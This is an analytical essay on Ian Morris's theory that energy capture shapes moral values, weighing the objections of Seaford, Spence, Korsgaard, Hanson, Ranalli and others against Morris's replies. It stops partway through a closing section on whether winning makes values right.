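# Seaford, Spence, Korsgaard and Atwood on Ian Morris's Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels, and Morris's Reply

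## Morris's theory of values and how the exchange was set up

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the Stanford historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy determines, in the long run, which moral values most of its members hold. The book grew out of two Tanner Lectures in Human Values that Morris gave at Princeton University in autumn 2012. The classicist Richard Seaford, the historian of China Jonathan Spence, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and the novelist Margaret Atwood responded to the lectures. The book prints their responses, followed by Morris's reply.

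Morris traces his question to 1982 and his first excavation in Greece, near the farming village of Assiros. An old man rode past the dig house on a donkey while an old woman walked beside him, bent under a sack. A student who spoke some Greek asked the man, Mr. George, why his wife wasn't riding. He replied that she didn't have a donkey. Back in Birmingham, Morris writes, a man who behaved like this would have seemed selfish or worse. In Assiros the arrangement was so natural that the question apparently struck Mr. George as simple-minded. Morris admits that the old man may have been teasing the students, but he was still riding while his wife walked. The book tries to explain what caused the difference between the two reactions, which Morris treats as a separate task from working out what the arrangement meant to the villagers.

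### From energy to values

Morris's explanation starts with energy capture, the energy a society takes from its surroundings as food, fuel and materials, usually measured per person per day. Energy capture limits how many people can live together and how densely. Population size and density in turn favour some ways of organising a society over others. An empire of sixty million, for example, cannot settle its affairs by talking, as a band of a few families can. Each form of organisation works better when its members hold certain values. The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2016 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes this last step as a kind of experiment in which societies try out different values, some do better than others, and over time most settle into the same broad pattern.

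Morris finds three such patterns in the last twenty thousand years, which he calls foraging, farming and fossil-fuel values. He treats them as ideal types, simplified models that no real society fits exactly. He compares them only on hierarchy and violence, topics he chose partly because they interest him. He suspects other values would show similar patterns, and says critics could falsify the theory by showing that they don't.

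| | Foraging | Farming | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture (kilocalories per person per day) | about 5,000 in the most successful societies | about 30,000 at the peak | about 230,000 in the West by the 1970s |
| Political hierarchy | wrong | right and natural | wrong |
| Economic hierarchy | wrong | right and natural | acceptable within limits |
| Gender hierarchy | mild, and taken for granted | right and natural | wrong |
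| Violence | acceptable in some disputes | legitimate for rulers, much less so for private people | wrong in almost all cases |

The energy figures in the table are Danaher's, and they are fairly consistent with Morris's later work. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), Morris revisits a 1971 estimate by the geoscientist Earl Cook that daily energy use had risen from about 2,000 kilocalories per person in *Homo habilis*, an early human species, to 230,000 in North America. Cook gave no sources, but Morris gathered his own data for the last sixteen thousand years and repeatedly got numbers close to Cook's.

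The 2022 paper also cites figures from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson that allow a rough check in a different unit. Chaisson measures the energy flowing through each gram of a system, and puts the earliest human societies at roughly 40,000 ergs per second per gram, the Roman and Han Chinese empires at seven or eight times that, and modern economies at 2 million. If the grams refer to human body mass, and people weigh 50 kilograms on average, these figures come to about 4,000, 31,000 and 207,000 kilocalories per person per day. The orders of magnitude therefore look right, though 230,000 applies to a rich society, not to every society that burns coal and oil. The charts in Morris's 2016 lecture *Each age gets the inequality it needs* therefore give a high, a low and a midpoint for each stage.

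Foragers have few ways of getting rich. Wild plants are scattered and game moves about, so nobody can fence off the food supply. A hunter who cannot store a big kill does better to share it and hope others will share with him later. If someone starts giving orders, the others mock him, and they can throw him out or leave. Morris explains relations between the sexes in a similar way. Men dominate forager bands, though abused wives often leave. Because the men have little property to pass on, they worry less than farmers do about whether their children are their own.

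Farmers do have something to pass on. A family needs fields, flocks, a house, wells and tools, and whoever inherits them has a far better chance of surviving. Peasant men therefore wanted to be certain of their heirs, and policed the virginity of daughters and the fidelity of wives. Farming also brought new work, since grain needs threshing, grinding and baking, and permanent houses need upkeep. Women could do these jobs while watching small children, so the men went out to the fields. Rulers above the household claimed to be close to the gods, or to be gods. Morris calls the resulting bargain the Old Deal, in which everyone has a proper place, some to command and others to obey. It also included forced labour, because neither kinship nor wages could raise enough workers for the harbours, roads and temples that large farming populations depended on.

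Fossil fuels removed most of these reasons. Machines made physical strength less important, contraception gave couples control over the number of their children, and appliances cut the time housework took. According to Brent Ranalli's review of the book, *Fueling Value Change* (2016), Morris also argues that the new energy made economies so dynamic that societies gained an advantage by dropping inherited rank and valuing individual initiative. Fossil-fuel societies still tolerate more economic inequality than foragers do, because unequal rewards give people a reason to work and invest, but they limit it through taxes and redistribution.

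The evidence for Morris's theory is uneven, as he says himself. Ancient foragers left no writing, and the modern foragers whom anthropologists have studied had all been in contact with farmers or industrial societies. Farming societies left millions of texts, but men from a small educated elite wrote nearly all of them, and the texts reveal little about the three-quarters or more of the population who did the farming. For the claim that farming needed patriarchy, Morris relies heavily on the absence of exceptions. He argues that if patriarchy had not been efficient, or if men and women had not both accepted it as just, the records would contain at least some farming societies arranged differently. This argument is persuasive about how farmers organised themselves, because people in several parts of the world took up farming independently and ended up with similar arrangements. It is much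 weaker about what women thought, since elite men wrote most of the records.

Ranalli attacks the parallel claim about slavery. He says that slavery was not universal among farmers, and that if extra labour on the land brought low returns, a landowner should have wanted fewer workers. He thinks slavery is a relation of power that economics alone cannot explain. Morris can partly answer this, because his claim covers all forced labour, including serfdom, and applies to building works as much as to farming. But even a universal institution may last because it benefits those who impose it, so finding forced labour nearly everywhere does not show that it was functionally necessary.

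Ranalli also doubts that energy should come first in Morris's causal chain. He points out that energy affects values only through social organisation, so organisation is the better thing to study. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar doubt in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (2015). In Hanson's view, Morris does little to compare energy with other possible main causes, but nothing else in the book seems to depend on energy being the main one. That seems right, since a reader can accept that farming favoured obedience without accepting that energy was the reason.

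### The thought each age needs

Morris holds that evolution has left all humans, and to some extent the other great apes, with a few core values: treating people fairly, being just, preventing harm, and holding some things sacred. However, the way people interpret these values changes. On this view, Mr. George and the students both cared about fairness but disagreed about what it required of a man with one donkey.

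Morris argues that each age interprets the core values in the way that helps its societies succeed. Philosophers call this functionalism about values, and Morris's slogan for it is "each age gets the thought it needs". He later extended the idea to inequality in the 2016 lecture, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. According to Danaher's account of the book, foraging societies average about 0.25 and farming societies about 0.48, while fossil-fuel societies seem to do best between 0.25 and 0.35. In a companion lecture, *Each Age Gets the Bloodshed it Needs* (2016), Morris claims that rates of violent death have fallen by 90 percent in twenty thousand years.

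Morris draws two conclusions, both qualified with "perhaps." The first is that moral philosophers who look for a single perfect system of values are wasting their time. Korsgaard objects to this at length because it seems to leave no room for asking whether any values are truly right. Morris's second conclusion is that the values people hold dearest today will stop being helpful fairly soon, when a new way of capturing energy arrives or the present one fails. People will then drop them, as their ancestors dropped the Old Deal.

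### Selection among societies

In his reply to his critics, Morris explains why peasants came to hold values that suited a farming society. He argues that societies compete, and that those whose values fit their circumstances badly lose ground over many generations. On this account, energy does not implant values in individuals, and peasants did not adopt deference because they had calculated what it would do for the harvest.

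Suppose that two farming peoples share a valley. One obeys its chiefs and the other makes fun of them, as foragers would. The obedient people can dig longer canals and raise larger armies, and after a few generations it has absorbed its neighbour or the neighbour has copied it. This can happen without anyone understanding it. Biologists and anthropologists call the general process multilevel selection, because groups compete with each other, as do the individuals within them. Selection at the two levels can work in opposite directions. In the 2022 paper, Morris adds that selection works at the level of the larger group only when the benefits of cooperating at that level outweigh the disadvantages it creates at lower levels.

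Hanson accepts this story for foragers and farmers. Both were so poor that a small disadvantage could wipe out a group. Morris estimates that a typical forager consumed about $1.10 a day and an ancient peasant around $2.00, in 1990 dollars. There was also plenty of time, with thousands of generations of foraging and a few hundred of farming, and history records cultures repeatedly displacing one another.

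Hanson replies that industrial society is too young and too rich for selection to have shaped its values much. It is less than a dozen generations old, most of its members are too rich to die of poverty, and its wars have been too few and too small to select for much. He allows that firms fail often enough for selection to shape how people organise work, but the values in question are grand ones such as democracy and gender equality. He cites the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of attitudes. According to Hanson, the changes it has tracked come from the same people changing their minds, and growing wealth is a substantial part of the reason. The changes owe little to successful nations displacing others, or to successful people displacing their neighbours. He concludes that human values were always conditional on wealth, and that people drift back towards what foragers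 valued as they get richer and the pressures of farming life ease. This would also explain why, in the table above, fossil-fuel values are closer to foraging values than to farming ones.

A further difficulty is that birth rates are low and falling in industrial societies, which is odd if selection favoured those societies' values. Morris answers in the book that the long-term effects are not yet known, which is true but gives no reason to believe now that the values are adaptive.

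Morris's later paper contains the basis for a better reply to Hanson, one that resolves the shortage of generations. People get their genes only from their parents but can pick up ideas from anyone, so cultural selection can work much faster than biological selection. A country can copy a prosperous rival's schools and courts within decades, and the copied values can spread without any society dying out.

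It helps less with the surveys. Selection by copying is at work if people become more tolerant because they have seen tolerance work well elsewhere, but not if they do so because they themselves have more money, in which case Hanson's explanation is the better one. We could tell the two apart by checking whether values follow contact with successful societies or follow income even where contact is slight. Hanson claims only that wealth explains a substantial part of the change, so copying may well account for some of the rest.

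The 2022 paper also changes the mechanism somewhat. Morris writes that cultural evolution works through human choice, and that the ideas that succeed are the ones most people in a given environment judge to bring the greatest good. This is a more plausible account of the last two centuries than competition among whole societies. It is also much closer to Hanson's view that people in new circumstances want different things and get them. Multilevel selection explains well how farming values spread, but it is at best part of the explanation of how fossil-fuel values did. This weakens the forecast that today's values will soon stop being useful. If wealth sustains those values, they could outlast oil and coal in any society that stays rich. Hanson does expect the next era to have new values, but only because he thinks wages will fall back to subsistence and competition will become fierce again.

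### The lectures and the book

Princeton University Press published the book in March 2015. Stephen Macedo, a political theorist at Princeton, edited it and wrote the introduction. Morris turned his two lectures into five chapters. The respondents have a chapter each, about 36 pages in total. Morris's reply, "My Correct Views on Everything", is about 59 pages long. He uses it partly to restate the theory, and he gives a fuller account of selection, which the respondents had not seen when they answered the lectures.

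## Seaford and Spence on what the three stages leave out

### Athens and other exceptions

Morris's category of farmers covers nearly everyone who lived in the ten thousand years before 1800. Seaford objects that classical Athens does not fit it. Athens was a farming society, but in the fifth and fourth centuries BC its male citizens voted on laws and wars in an open assembly and filled most public offices by lot. On Morris's account, farmers should have thought political hierarchy right and natural. Pitetti's (2017) review of the book in the journal *Ecozon@* quotes Seaford's conclusion that Athens "cannot be marginalized as merely 'qualifying' rather than challenging the model". If Seaford is right, farming could support quite different kinds of politics.

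Athenian citizens were political equals, but they owned slaves and kept women out of politics. They therefore departed from farming values on political hierarchy but not on gender or forced labour. Still, Morris compares his three stages on only three kinds of hierarchy and on violence, so it would matter if his account clearly failed on one of these.

Morris answers that trade brought Athens extra energy. Ships carried in food and materials that the city's own land could not supply, which eased the limits of farming without removing them. The Athenians could therefore move some way towards the values of fossil-fuel societies, as the Venetians did later.

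Ranalli complains that Morris never explains how Egyptian potash in Athens, or spices in Venice, led to egalitarian values. Ranalli's own explanation does not rely on energy. He argues that a society that lives by trade gives people room for initiative, lets some of them rise, and encourages free thinking. Its merchants also need laws that are accountable to the citizens. He therefore expects a mercantile city to resemble an industrial society more than a feudal one, however much energy each captures.

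Morris's own energy estimates support Ranalli here, because they put the Roman Empire near the peak for farming societies. If extra energy made farmers more egalitarian, Romans under the emperors should have been at least as egalitarian as the Athenians, and they weren't. Morris could reply that the empire was far too large to govern by assembly, while Athens had a few tens of thousands of citizens. This seems a better reply than the one about trade. But then size explains the difference, and energy matters only because it usually makes societies larger.

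Ranalli attributes the dynamism of Athens, compared with its neighbours, partly to its relative equality. If this is right, equality also helped to bring in the trade that Morris uses to explain equality.

However, Ranalli's explanation does not extend easily to the rest of Greece. Morris (2022), in *Stop making sense*, accepts that signs of massive, institutionalised inequality are hard to find in most Greek city-states between 700 and 300 BC. Many were small and lived mostly off their own fields, so neither seaborne energy nor a merchant's way of life explains them well, and their size may explain more.

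If Morris inferred the extra energy from the egalitarian politics, the trade reply would make his theory impossible to refute, because he could attribute extra energy to any egalitarian farming state. To avoid this, he would have to measure the energy separately and accept that an egalitarian farming state without the extra energy counts against his theory.

The theory as a whole could still be refuted by many exceptional cities, but not by one, because its claims are about what is typical. Hanson also thinks that the basic patterns hold despite exceptions, and Peter Turchin, reviewing Morris in *Science*, praised the book for its "bold, clearly formulated hypothesis". In *Stop making sense*, Morris lists some predictions of evolutionary theories of society. Farming societies should generally be more unequal than foraging ones, agrarian empires more unequal than smaller farming groups, and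 larger cities more hierarchical than smaller ones. He fairly asks critics how many exceptions would disprove such claims, whether one, two or three, or a majority of cases, but he doesn't give a number himself.

The economist Alberto Bisin gives a reason to expect more cases like Athens. In *The Evolution of Value Systems* (2017), he points out that models of social norms usually have several stable outcomes. Drivers can all keep to the left or all keep to the right, and once they do, nobody gains by switching alone. Two farming peoples could settle on different values in the same way, and neither set would have to be the best available.

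Competition between societies may not narrow the options either, because Morris does not say exactly what counts as winning. One society may dominate through its army and another through its output, and these advantages can favour different institutions. Bisin contrasts this with a 2013 model by the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica, in which societies expand through conflict and those that produce the most beyond subsistence win. That assumption yields definite predictions, such as property requirements for marriage, which hold down population and so leave a larger surplus. On Bisin's view, explaining Athens's politics does not require a special supply of energy, since they may have been one of several arrangements open to farmers. This does not explain why so many farmers ended up with kings, the pattern Morris's theory explains best.

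*The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by anthropologist David Graeber and archaeologist David Wengrow, attacks uniform stages more broadly. In *Do Things Have to Be This Way?*, an extract published in Sapiens, they write that a surprising number of the earliest cities had "no need for authoritarian rulers". They also describe peoples who changed their politics with the seasons. The Cheyenne and Lakota lived in small bands without chiefs for most of the year, but for the autumn bison hunt they appointed chiefs and a police force that could whip or even kill offenders. Graeber and Wengrow think it silly to say that such people evolved into a state every November and back into a band every spring.

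Morris replies that evolutionists have long been able to explain this. The Shoshone of the Great Basin gave "rabbit bosses" wide powers during communal hunts. Those powers lapsed when the hunt ended, because there was too little food for the families to stay together, and once scattered they had no use for a leader. This is convincing, since both peoples changed their organisation when their food supply changed.

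Morris has more trouble explaining the cities. He grants that several large early settlements, including those of the Indus Valley and the Ukrainian mega-sites, show few signs of entrenched inequality, though specialists dispute how equal they were. He replies that the vast majority of ancient cities did have rich and powerful rulers, and that a good theory must explain both the trend and the exceptions. But he also says that nobody knows why a few urban systems managed without palaces, which fits poorly with his confidence that trade explains Athens.

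### Peasants and the feel of the past

Seaford also doubts that farmers accepted their kings as fully as Morris thinks. He asks why the "grumbling resentment" of peasants should not count as evidence of an egalitarianism they lacked the power to act on. The elite men who wrote the surviving texts had little reason to record what ploughmen said about their masters, so it is hard to settle this from the texts.

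Rebellions are some evidence for Seaford. Ranalli counts the recurrent peasant wars as examples of what anthropologists call counter-dominance, a tendency to resist anyone who tries to dominate. He thinks humans inherited both this tendency and the will to power it opposes, and he also sees it when foragers ridicule arrogant young hunters. He adds that farming societies often had at least two layers, with a warrior class far keener on hierarchy and violence than the farmers beneath it. If so, the values Morris attributes to farming societies may belong mainly to the people on top.

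But rebellions are hard to interpret. In the English rising of 1381, the preacher John Ball challenged the whole idea of rank by asking who had been the gentleman when Adam dug and Eve span. Yet the rebels professed loyalty to the young king, and a chronicler reports that their leader, Wat Tyler, wanted to abolish all lordship except the king's. They hated their landlords but took monarchy for granted. They were neither the farmers Morris describes, who thought their place natural, nor full egalitarians waiting for their chance.

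Resentment is a problem for Morris because competition between societies acts on what people do, whatever their values. A peasant who digs a canal because he fears a beating digs the same canal as one who thinks that kings deserve obedience. If fear was enough, farming societies could have prospered even if most of their members didn't hold farming values. Morris could answer that rulers whose peasants believed in them spent less on guards and did better in the long run. That is plausible, but it requires only that enough peasants believed enough of the time. Bisin makes a related complaint, that Morris projects values almost directly onto institutions, as if hierarchical institutions always came with hierarchical values.

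According to Pitetti, Spence finds "a certain blandness" in Morris's picture of the world and no deeper feeling of what it was like to live in any of the societies Morris describes. Spence closes with remarks on information technology and cyber warfare.

Morris replies that he is trying to explain values, which is a different job from understanding them from within. Mr. George and his neighbours could have told a visitor what it meant in Assiros for a man to ride while his wife walked, but not why farmers on several continents arrived at similar arrangements. To explain that, Morris has to leave out most of what made any one village distinctive. He writes that ideal types make up in clarity for what they lose in reality. He accepts that his approach is reductionist, but says that all scholarship is, and that critics should ask how much reduction a given problem requires.

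Pitetti agrees that every scholar simplifies, but calls this reply flippant and irresponsible. He thinks readers should ask how well a scholar has avoided the ways simplification can mislead, and judges that Morris's types obscure more than they reveal. He offers Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011), which also ties politics to energy, as a better model. Mitchell examines how and where people built coal mines, oil wells and pipelines, and how the differences affected struggles between owners, workers and the communities that depended on the fuel.

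Mitchell's question was narrower, however, and a history of coal and oil over two centuries cannot explain why Roman and Chinese farmers both lived under emperors. Morris's own test also covers Pitetti's worry, since a simplification that hides something important has gone too far for the problem at hand. To pass that test, Morris has to show that what he left out would not change the answer, and pointing out that everybody simplifies does not show this.

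Morris can probably do without most of what Spence wants. A vivid account of a Ming dynasty village would make the book richer without giving a new reason for the spread of kings. Seaford's point about peasant resentment is harder to set aside, because Morris has to know whether peasants thought hierarchy was right before he can explain why they did. Finding that out requires some understanding of how peasants themselves saw it, so Morris's defence works better against Spence than against Seaford.

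### Ideology and common sense

Seaford's most hostile charge is that the theory is itself ideology, by which he means ideas that make a ruling group's interests look natural. Morris explains the past through competition, efficiency and quantities of energy. Seaford says these are the assumptions of capitalism, which begin to look like laws of human life when applied to twenty thousand years of history. He uses Morris's own slogan against him, finding his arguments "closer to the ideas of our ruling class" than to the thought the present age needs. According to Bisin, Seaford also objects that a theory that reduces values to adaptations cannot capture the part they play in overturning one class's rule over another.

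The charge is odd, given how close Morris's theory is to Marx's. Bisin notes that Marx also thought the way people produce things shapes their institutions and culture, and finds it strange that Morris does not discuss him. But Marx thought the prevailing ideas of an age serve its ruling class, whereas Morris thinks they help the whole society succeed.

Morris's theory could be true even if its origins were capitalist. Marx remarked in 1862 that Darwin had rediscovered English society, with its competition and new markets, among the beasts and plants, yet natural selection is real. Farming peoples also conquered and displaced one another long before capitalism. Seaford's objection about efficiency is stronger. As Bisin explains, competition between groups need not produce efficient institutions, because individuals within a group often do better by letting others make the sacrifices that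 cooperation requires. The fact that farming values lasted is therefore weak evidence that they worked well for farmers in general, as opposed to those who collected the rents.

Morris instead defends himself by taking ideology to mean a pack of lies from which someone benefits, and arguing that common sense soon exposes self-serving lies. Pitetti describes how Morris compares critics of ideology to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, searching behind the curtain for a manipulative wizard whom Morris thinks modern academics have imagined.

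This does not answer Seaford's point, because people can sincerely believe an idea that serves the powerful. Experience also does not correct every false belief. A peasant can check whether the granary is full, but if he has never lived without a king, he cannot easily check whether he would eat better without one. Rulers claimed for thousands of years to be gods or close to the gods. Either this was not a self-serving lie, or common sense took a very long time to expose it. Morris could say that the claim lasted because it held useful societies together. That would fit his theory well, but would also mean that a false and self-serving belief can survive for as long as it is useful.

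Pitetti notices that Morris changes what he means by "common sense". Morris first defines it as the ability to learn from experience, and two pages later equates it with embracing markets and wage labour. Morris may mean only that people who tried wage labour usually preferred it to serfdom, which is plausible. But to show that experience taught them this, he would need to know what other choices they had. Without knowing that, he has presented a preference typical of one economic system as a conclusion of human reason, which is what Seaford accused him of doing.

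Pitetti finds the same blindness in Morris's story about a research trip to Kenya. Morris and his companion arrived determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists, who had underpaid locals carry their belongings. They soon found that they could not fend for themselves, and hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris takes this to illustrate that each age gets the thought it needs, since life in a farming society had made him accept a hierarchy he disapproved of at home. Pitetti answers that Kenya and England do not belong to different ages. Poor countries supply resources to the fossil-fuel economy, so Morris had already relied on the labour of people like these women in England, though he saw it only when he went to Kenya.

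Pitetti overstates this a little, because a woman who carries water by hand faces many of the constraints of farming life whatever her country exports. But Morris's story is weak evidence, because he changed his behaviour during a single trip, while in his theory values change through competition between societies over generations. Fossil-fuel values also allow hiring people for wages, so the two students did not need a farmer's values to make the arrangement, though they may have felt uncomfortable about it. Pitetti accepts that material circumstances shape values, but objects to how Morris uses the idea, which he says gives the book the flavour of "an apologia for power".

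In his introduction, Macedo raises nearly the opposite suspicion, asking whether Morris's appeal to common sense is covertly egalitarian. If ordinary people see through self-serving lies, a hierarchy can last only when those at the bottom have judged it acceptable. This gives a peasant's judgement the same weight as a king's in every age. Morris says that farmers needed to believe in hierarchy, but he defends that claim by treating them all as competent judges of their rulers.

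## Korsgaard on the values people hold and the values they ought to hold

Korsgaard (2015), in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, objects that Morris leaves no room for the possibility that farmers sincerely believed kings and husbands deserved obedience and were still wrong. She distinguishes positive values, which people in a given society actually hold, from real moral values, which people ought to hold whether or not they do. When the old man in Assiros rode his donkey while his wife walked, he probably did nothing wrong by the positive values of his village, but Korsgaard thinks there is still an answer to whether he treated her fairly.

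A historian might say that this question is for philosophers, and that he only wants to know why people in Assiros thought as they did. Korsgaard argues that Morris cannot keep the two questions apart so easily. Her argument has five steps:

1. Values can do the social work that Morris assigns them only if people take them to be really right.
2. Anyone who values things assumes that valuing can be done well or badly.
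3. It is therefore fair to ask whether a farmer who came to believe Morris's theory could keep his values.
4. The human capacity to value may tend towards real moral values, though ideology and hardship distort it.
5. Morris treats science as something that improves, and not merely as thought that suits its age. Perhaps ethics improves too.

### Could a farmer believe the theory?

Suppose a lord claims a third of every harvest. A tenant who thinks he owes it will hand it over even when nobody checks. If he thinks instead that belief in lords merely helps farming societies compete, he has a reason to want his neighbours to believe in them, but not much reason to hand over grain he could hide. Farming values therefore work best when farmers don't see them as useful devices. Morris can accept this, since he thinks most farmers held their values sincerely.

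Korsgaard says that values must seem right in order to work, but it doesn't follow that any values are right. A village may keep its well clean because everyone believes that a spirit punishes people who foul it. The belief keeps the water safe even though there is no spirit. The philosopher J. L. Mackie took this view of morality as a whole in *Ethics* (1977), where he argued that people who make moral judgements claim to describe objective values, and that there are none. Mackie could accept Korsgaard's point, so she needs the rest of her argument to show that some values are right.

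Korsgaard next considers what it is like to value something. A man who regrets having admired a bully in his youth thinks he made a mistake, not just that his tastes have changed. Farmers made such judgements too, for instance when they decided that a king they had trusted was unjust. Morris's theory explains why people come to have certain values, but someone wondering whether to keep admiring a person wants to know whether that person deserves it.

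This is why Korsgaard asks about a farmer who learns the theory. She had used a similar test in her own Tanner Lectures at Cambridge, *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992). There she imagines a theory on which people have moral instincts because those instincts preserve the species. The theory might explain perfectly why people behave well. But morality sometimes requires great sacrifices, even of a person's life, and someone who believed the theory could still wonder why he should give up so much for an instinct. She concludes that an account of morality should let people understand where their morality comes from and still think they are right to follow it.

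A peasant woman who obeys her husband because she thinks it right might learn from Morris that such obedience helps farming societies succeed. If she then went on obeying because she wants her village to survive, she would value obedience only as a means to that end, and she would have no reason to obey if another arrangement fed the village equally well.

People sometimes accept a hierarchy knowingly. In the First Book of Samuel, the Israelites ask for a king, and the prophet Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his army, the best of their fields and a tenth of their grain. They insist, because other nations have kings and they want one to lead them in battle. This is close to Morris's own explanation of monarchy, and here the farmers give it themselves. However, Samuel anoints Saul as God's chosen ruler, and David later refuses to kill Saul because he thinks the office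 is sacred. This fits Korsgaard's view that usefulness alone is a weak support for obedience.

### From valuing to real values

So far Korsgaard has shown at most that people must believe in real moral values. Her reason for thinking that there are some is an argument that she attributed to Kant in a 1986 paper and returns to in *Valuing Our Humanity*. A rational person cannot decide to pursue something without regarding it as good. But most of the things people pursue are good only because they matter to somebody. Someone who pursues them must therefore think that what matters to her is important, and in that sense she must value herself. She values herself simply as a being who can value things, and Korsgaard argues that consistency then requires her to value everyone else who can.

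If this argument works, a slaveholder who values anything at all is committed to a value that condemns slavery, however his society gets its energy. One objection is that something people must presuppose may still be false, as with the spirit in the well. Korsgaard can reply that values, unlike planets, don't exist independently of valuers, so a value to which every valuer is committed is as real as a value can be. On this view, showing that humans invented morality would not show that it isn't real.

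The other objection is that a lord may value himself as a lord rather than as a human being. He would then see no inconsistency in ignoring what matters to his ploughmen. Korsgaard would say that his rank matters only because he cares about it, so he must also value the capacity to care, which his ploughmen share. But he may reply that his caring matters to him because it is his. Philosophers still argue over whether valuing your own capacity to care commits you to valuing it in others, and Korsgaard's case for real moral values largely depends on that step.

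If people have a capacity that tends towards real moral values, Korsgaard also needs to explain why so many of them got those values wrong for ten thousand years. She suggests that when farming first allowed people to amass power and property, "forms of ideology set in that distorted real moral values", and that science and widespread literacy are only now beginning to correct the distortion. This would explain the resemblance between foraging and fossil-fuel values without Hanson's appeal to wealth.

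Either Korsgaard's view or Morris's could explain a contrast that Bisin mentions. In Cuba, the regions of sugar plantations worked by slaves developed an authoritarian culture, while tobacco farming was associated with a more liberal one. Both were farming, so farming alone cannot explain the difference. Korsgaard could say that the sugar planters had more power to protect and so needed ideology more. Morris could say that sugar rewarded large gangs under close control while tobacco rewarded careful individual work, so each kind of work led to the values that suited it.

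Violence is harder for Korsgaard to explain. Foragers had little property and no ruling class to spread an ideology, yet they tolerated more violence than later societies. Morris puts the chance of dying violently at perhaps 10 percent in an average forager band, about half that in a farming society, and 0.7 percent today. Korsgaard can blame hardship, which she thinks also distorts values. But if either ideology or hardship can explain away a bad result, it is hard to say how history would have looked different if the capacity to value did not tend towards real moral values.

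Her optimism about literacy also needs some qualification, because reading could spread the ideology as well as correct it. Most Swedish adults could read by the late eighteenth century, well before Sweden industrialised, largely because the Lutheran church examined households on the catechism. The catechism included a table of duties requiring wives to obey their husbands and subjects to obey their rulers.

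### Why science should be different

Morris presents his theory as an improvement on earlier ones. Ranalli credits him with rehabilitating "philosophical history", the search for large patterns in the human past, by arguing that its explanations improve as anthropology and history do. If each age simply got the thought it needed, Morris's theory would be one more product of the fossil-fuel age, and we would have no reason to prefer it to what farmers believed about their own origins. Morris evidently thinks the evidence gives us a reason to prefer it. Korsgaard asks why ethics could not improve in the same way.

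An archaeologist can check the age of a village by dating its charcoal, but no comparable test shows that slavery is wrong. Part of ethics still improves in the same way science does, because moral views rest partly on factual ones. Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and were therefore natural slaves. Men gave similar reasons for keeping women out of universities. Anyone who justified a hierarchy in this way was mistaken about the facts, even if the hierarchy increased the harvest.

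That is enough to show that some farming values were worse supported than fossil-fuel ones. It doesn't fully establish Korsgaard's position, since a slaveholder could know that his slaves deliberated as well as he did and not care. But it does mean that Morris cannot simply say that science improves while values only adapt.

### Morris's reply

Morris answers that the distinction between positive and real moral values is meaningless, because positive values are the only kind there are. When he calls something wrong, he means it violates his own, fossil-fuel interpretation of the core values. He knows this takes him outside his field. He quotes the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who once asked a speaker at an archaeology conference why a good archaeologist was trying to be "a bad philosopher", but Morris does not take the question as a warning.

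The word "interpretation" causes Morris some trouble. Someone who interprets a contract can get its terms wrong. If fairness is a core value that farmers and students interpret differently, it makes sense to ask whose interpretation is better. Morris could avoid that question by treating core values as only feelings, such as anger at being cheated, which each society attaches to different things. But then "interpretation" is a misleading word, and he has less reason to say that the old man and the students both cared about fairness.

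Morris also accuses Korsgaard and Seaford of essentialism. He thinks they assume that humans would hold a default set of values if nothing interfered, and that they mistake the values of their own age for that default. He finds it "an odd activity" to imagine people free from the need to capture energy and then speculate about their morals, since nobody has ever lived that way.

Korsgaard's history is open to the accusation, since it treats farming as the exception and has science and literacy lead people back to roughly what a Harvard philosopher already believes. However, her argument about valuing starts from the act of valuing rather than from a list of default values. Farmers valued things as much as anyone, and she asks what they committed themselves to by doing so, which doesn't require her to imagine people who never had to find food.

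Opposition to hierarchy also appeared in farming societies. The Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria reports that the Essenes, a religious sect of his time, kept no slaves and condemned slaveholders as unjust. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached that nobody could own a being who bore the image of God. Such people were rare, as Morris's theory would predict. But they show that people could condemn slavery before the fossil-fuel age, so condemning ancient slavery today need not mean projecting modern values onto the past.

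### What Morris's condemnation of the Taliban claims

In October 2012 a gunman from the Pakistani Taliban shot fifteen-year-old Malala Yousafzai in the head because she had campaigned for girls' education. Korsgaard and Morris both condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls and women. Korsgaard thinks it violates real moral values and would have been just as wrong in ancient Egypt. Morris objects to the Taliban's "backwardness", meaning that they hold on to farming values in a fossil-fuel age. On this view, as Ranalli complains, their repressive values are wrong only because they are out of date.

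That is a strange reason to object to shooting a girl, and by Morris's own standard it seems to fail in much of the territory the Taliban control. Most Afghans live in the countryside, and many of them farm. If farming values suited rural Kenya, as Morris concluded from his research trip, it is hard to see why they are out of date in rural Afghanistan. He could reply that the energy system of the whole world is what matters, as Pitetti says about Kenya, but that would undo the lesson Morris drew from his trip.

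Morris's other account, that wrong conduct is whatever violates his fossil-fuel interpretation of the core values, avoids this problem but raises another. A Taliban commander could agree that keeping girls out of school violates fossil-fuel values, but he would reject those values. If Morris only means to report what his own values forbid, his account implies that he and the commander don't disagree, when they plainly do.

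In an interview, *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris moves easily between senses of "right". He says that energy flows set the costs and benefits of people's decisions, so that those who choose "the right thing" gain by it, even though they cannot know what it is. Here the right thing is whatever turns out to benefit them. He also says that by the end of the nineteenth century someone who defended slavery was starting to look like a crackpot. That describes how an opinion lost its respectability, but Korsgaard would say that the opinion was just as wrong when respectable people held it.

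Morris has a better option than either of his accounts. He could adopt expressivism and say that condemning the Taliban means opposing what they do and urging others to oppose it, without describing any moral fact. This explains how he and the commander can disagree, since one opposes what the other supports, and it doesn't require real moral values in Korsgaard's sense. It would also explain how Morris can believe his theory and keep his values. Without that explanation, the fact that he does both is evidence against Korsgaard's claim that someone who believed the theory would find this difficult. But an expressivist who opposes the shooting presumably does so because of what it did to a girl, so Morris would have to stop giving backwardness as his reason.

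### Winning and being right

In his introduction, Macedo imagines an authoritarian system outcompeting democracy. Morris's theory would seem to imply that authoritarian values had become the ones the age needed, and Macedo asks whether that would make them right.

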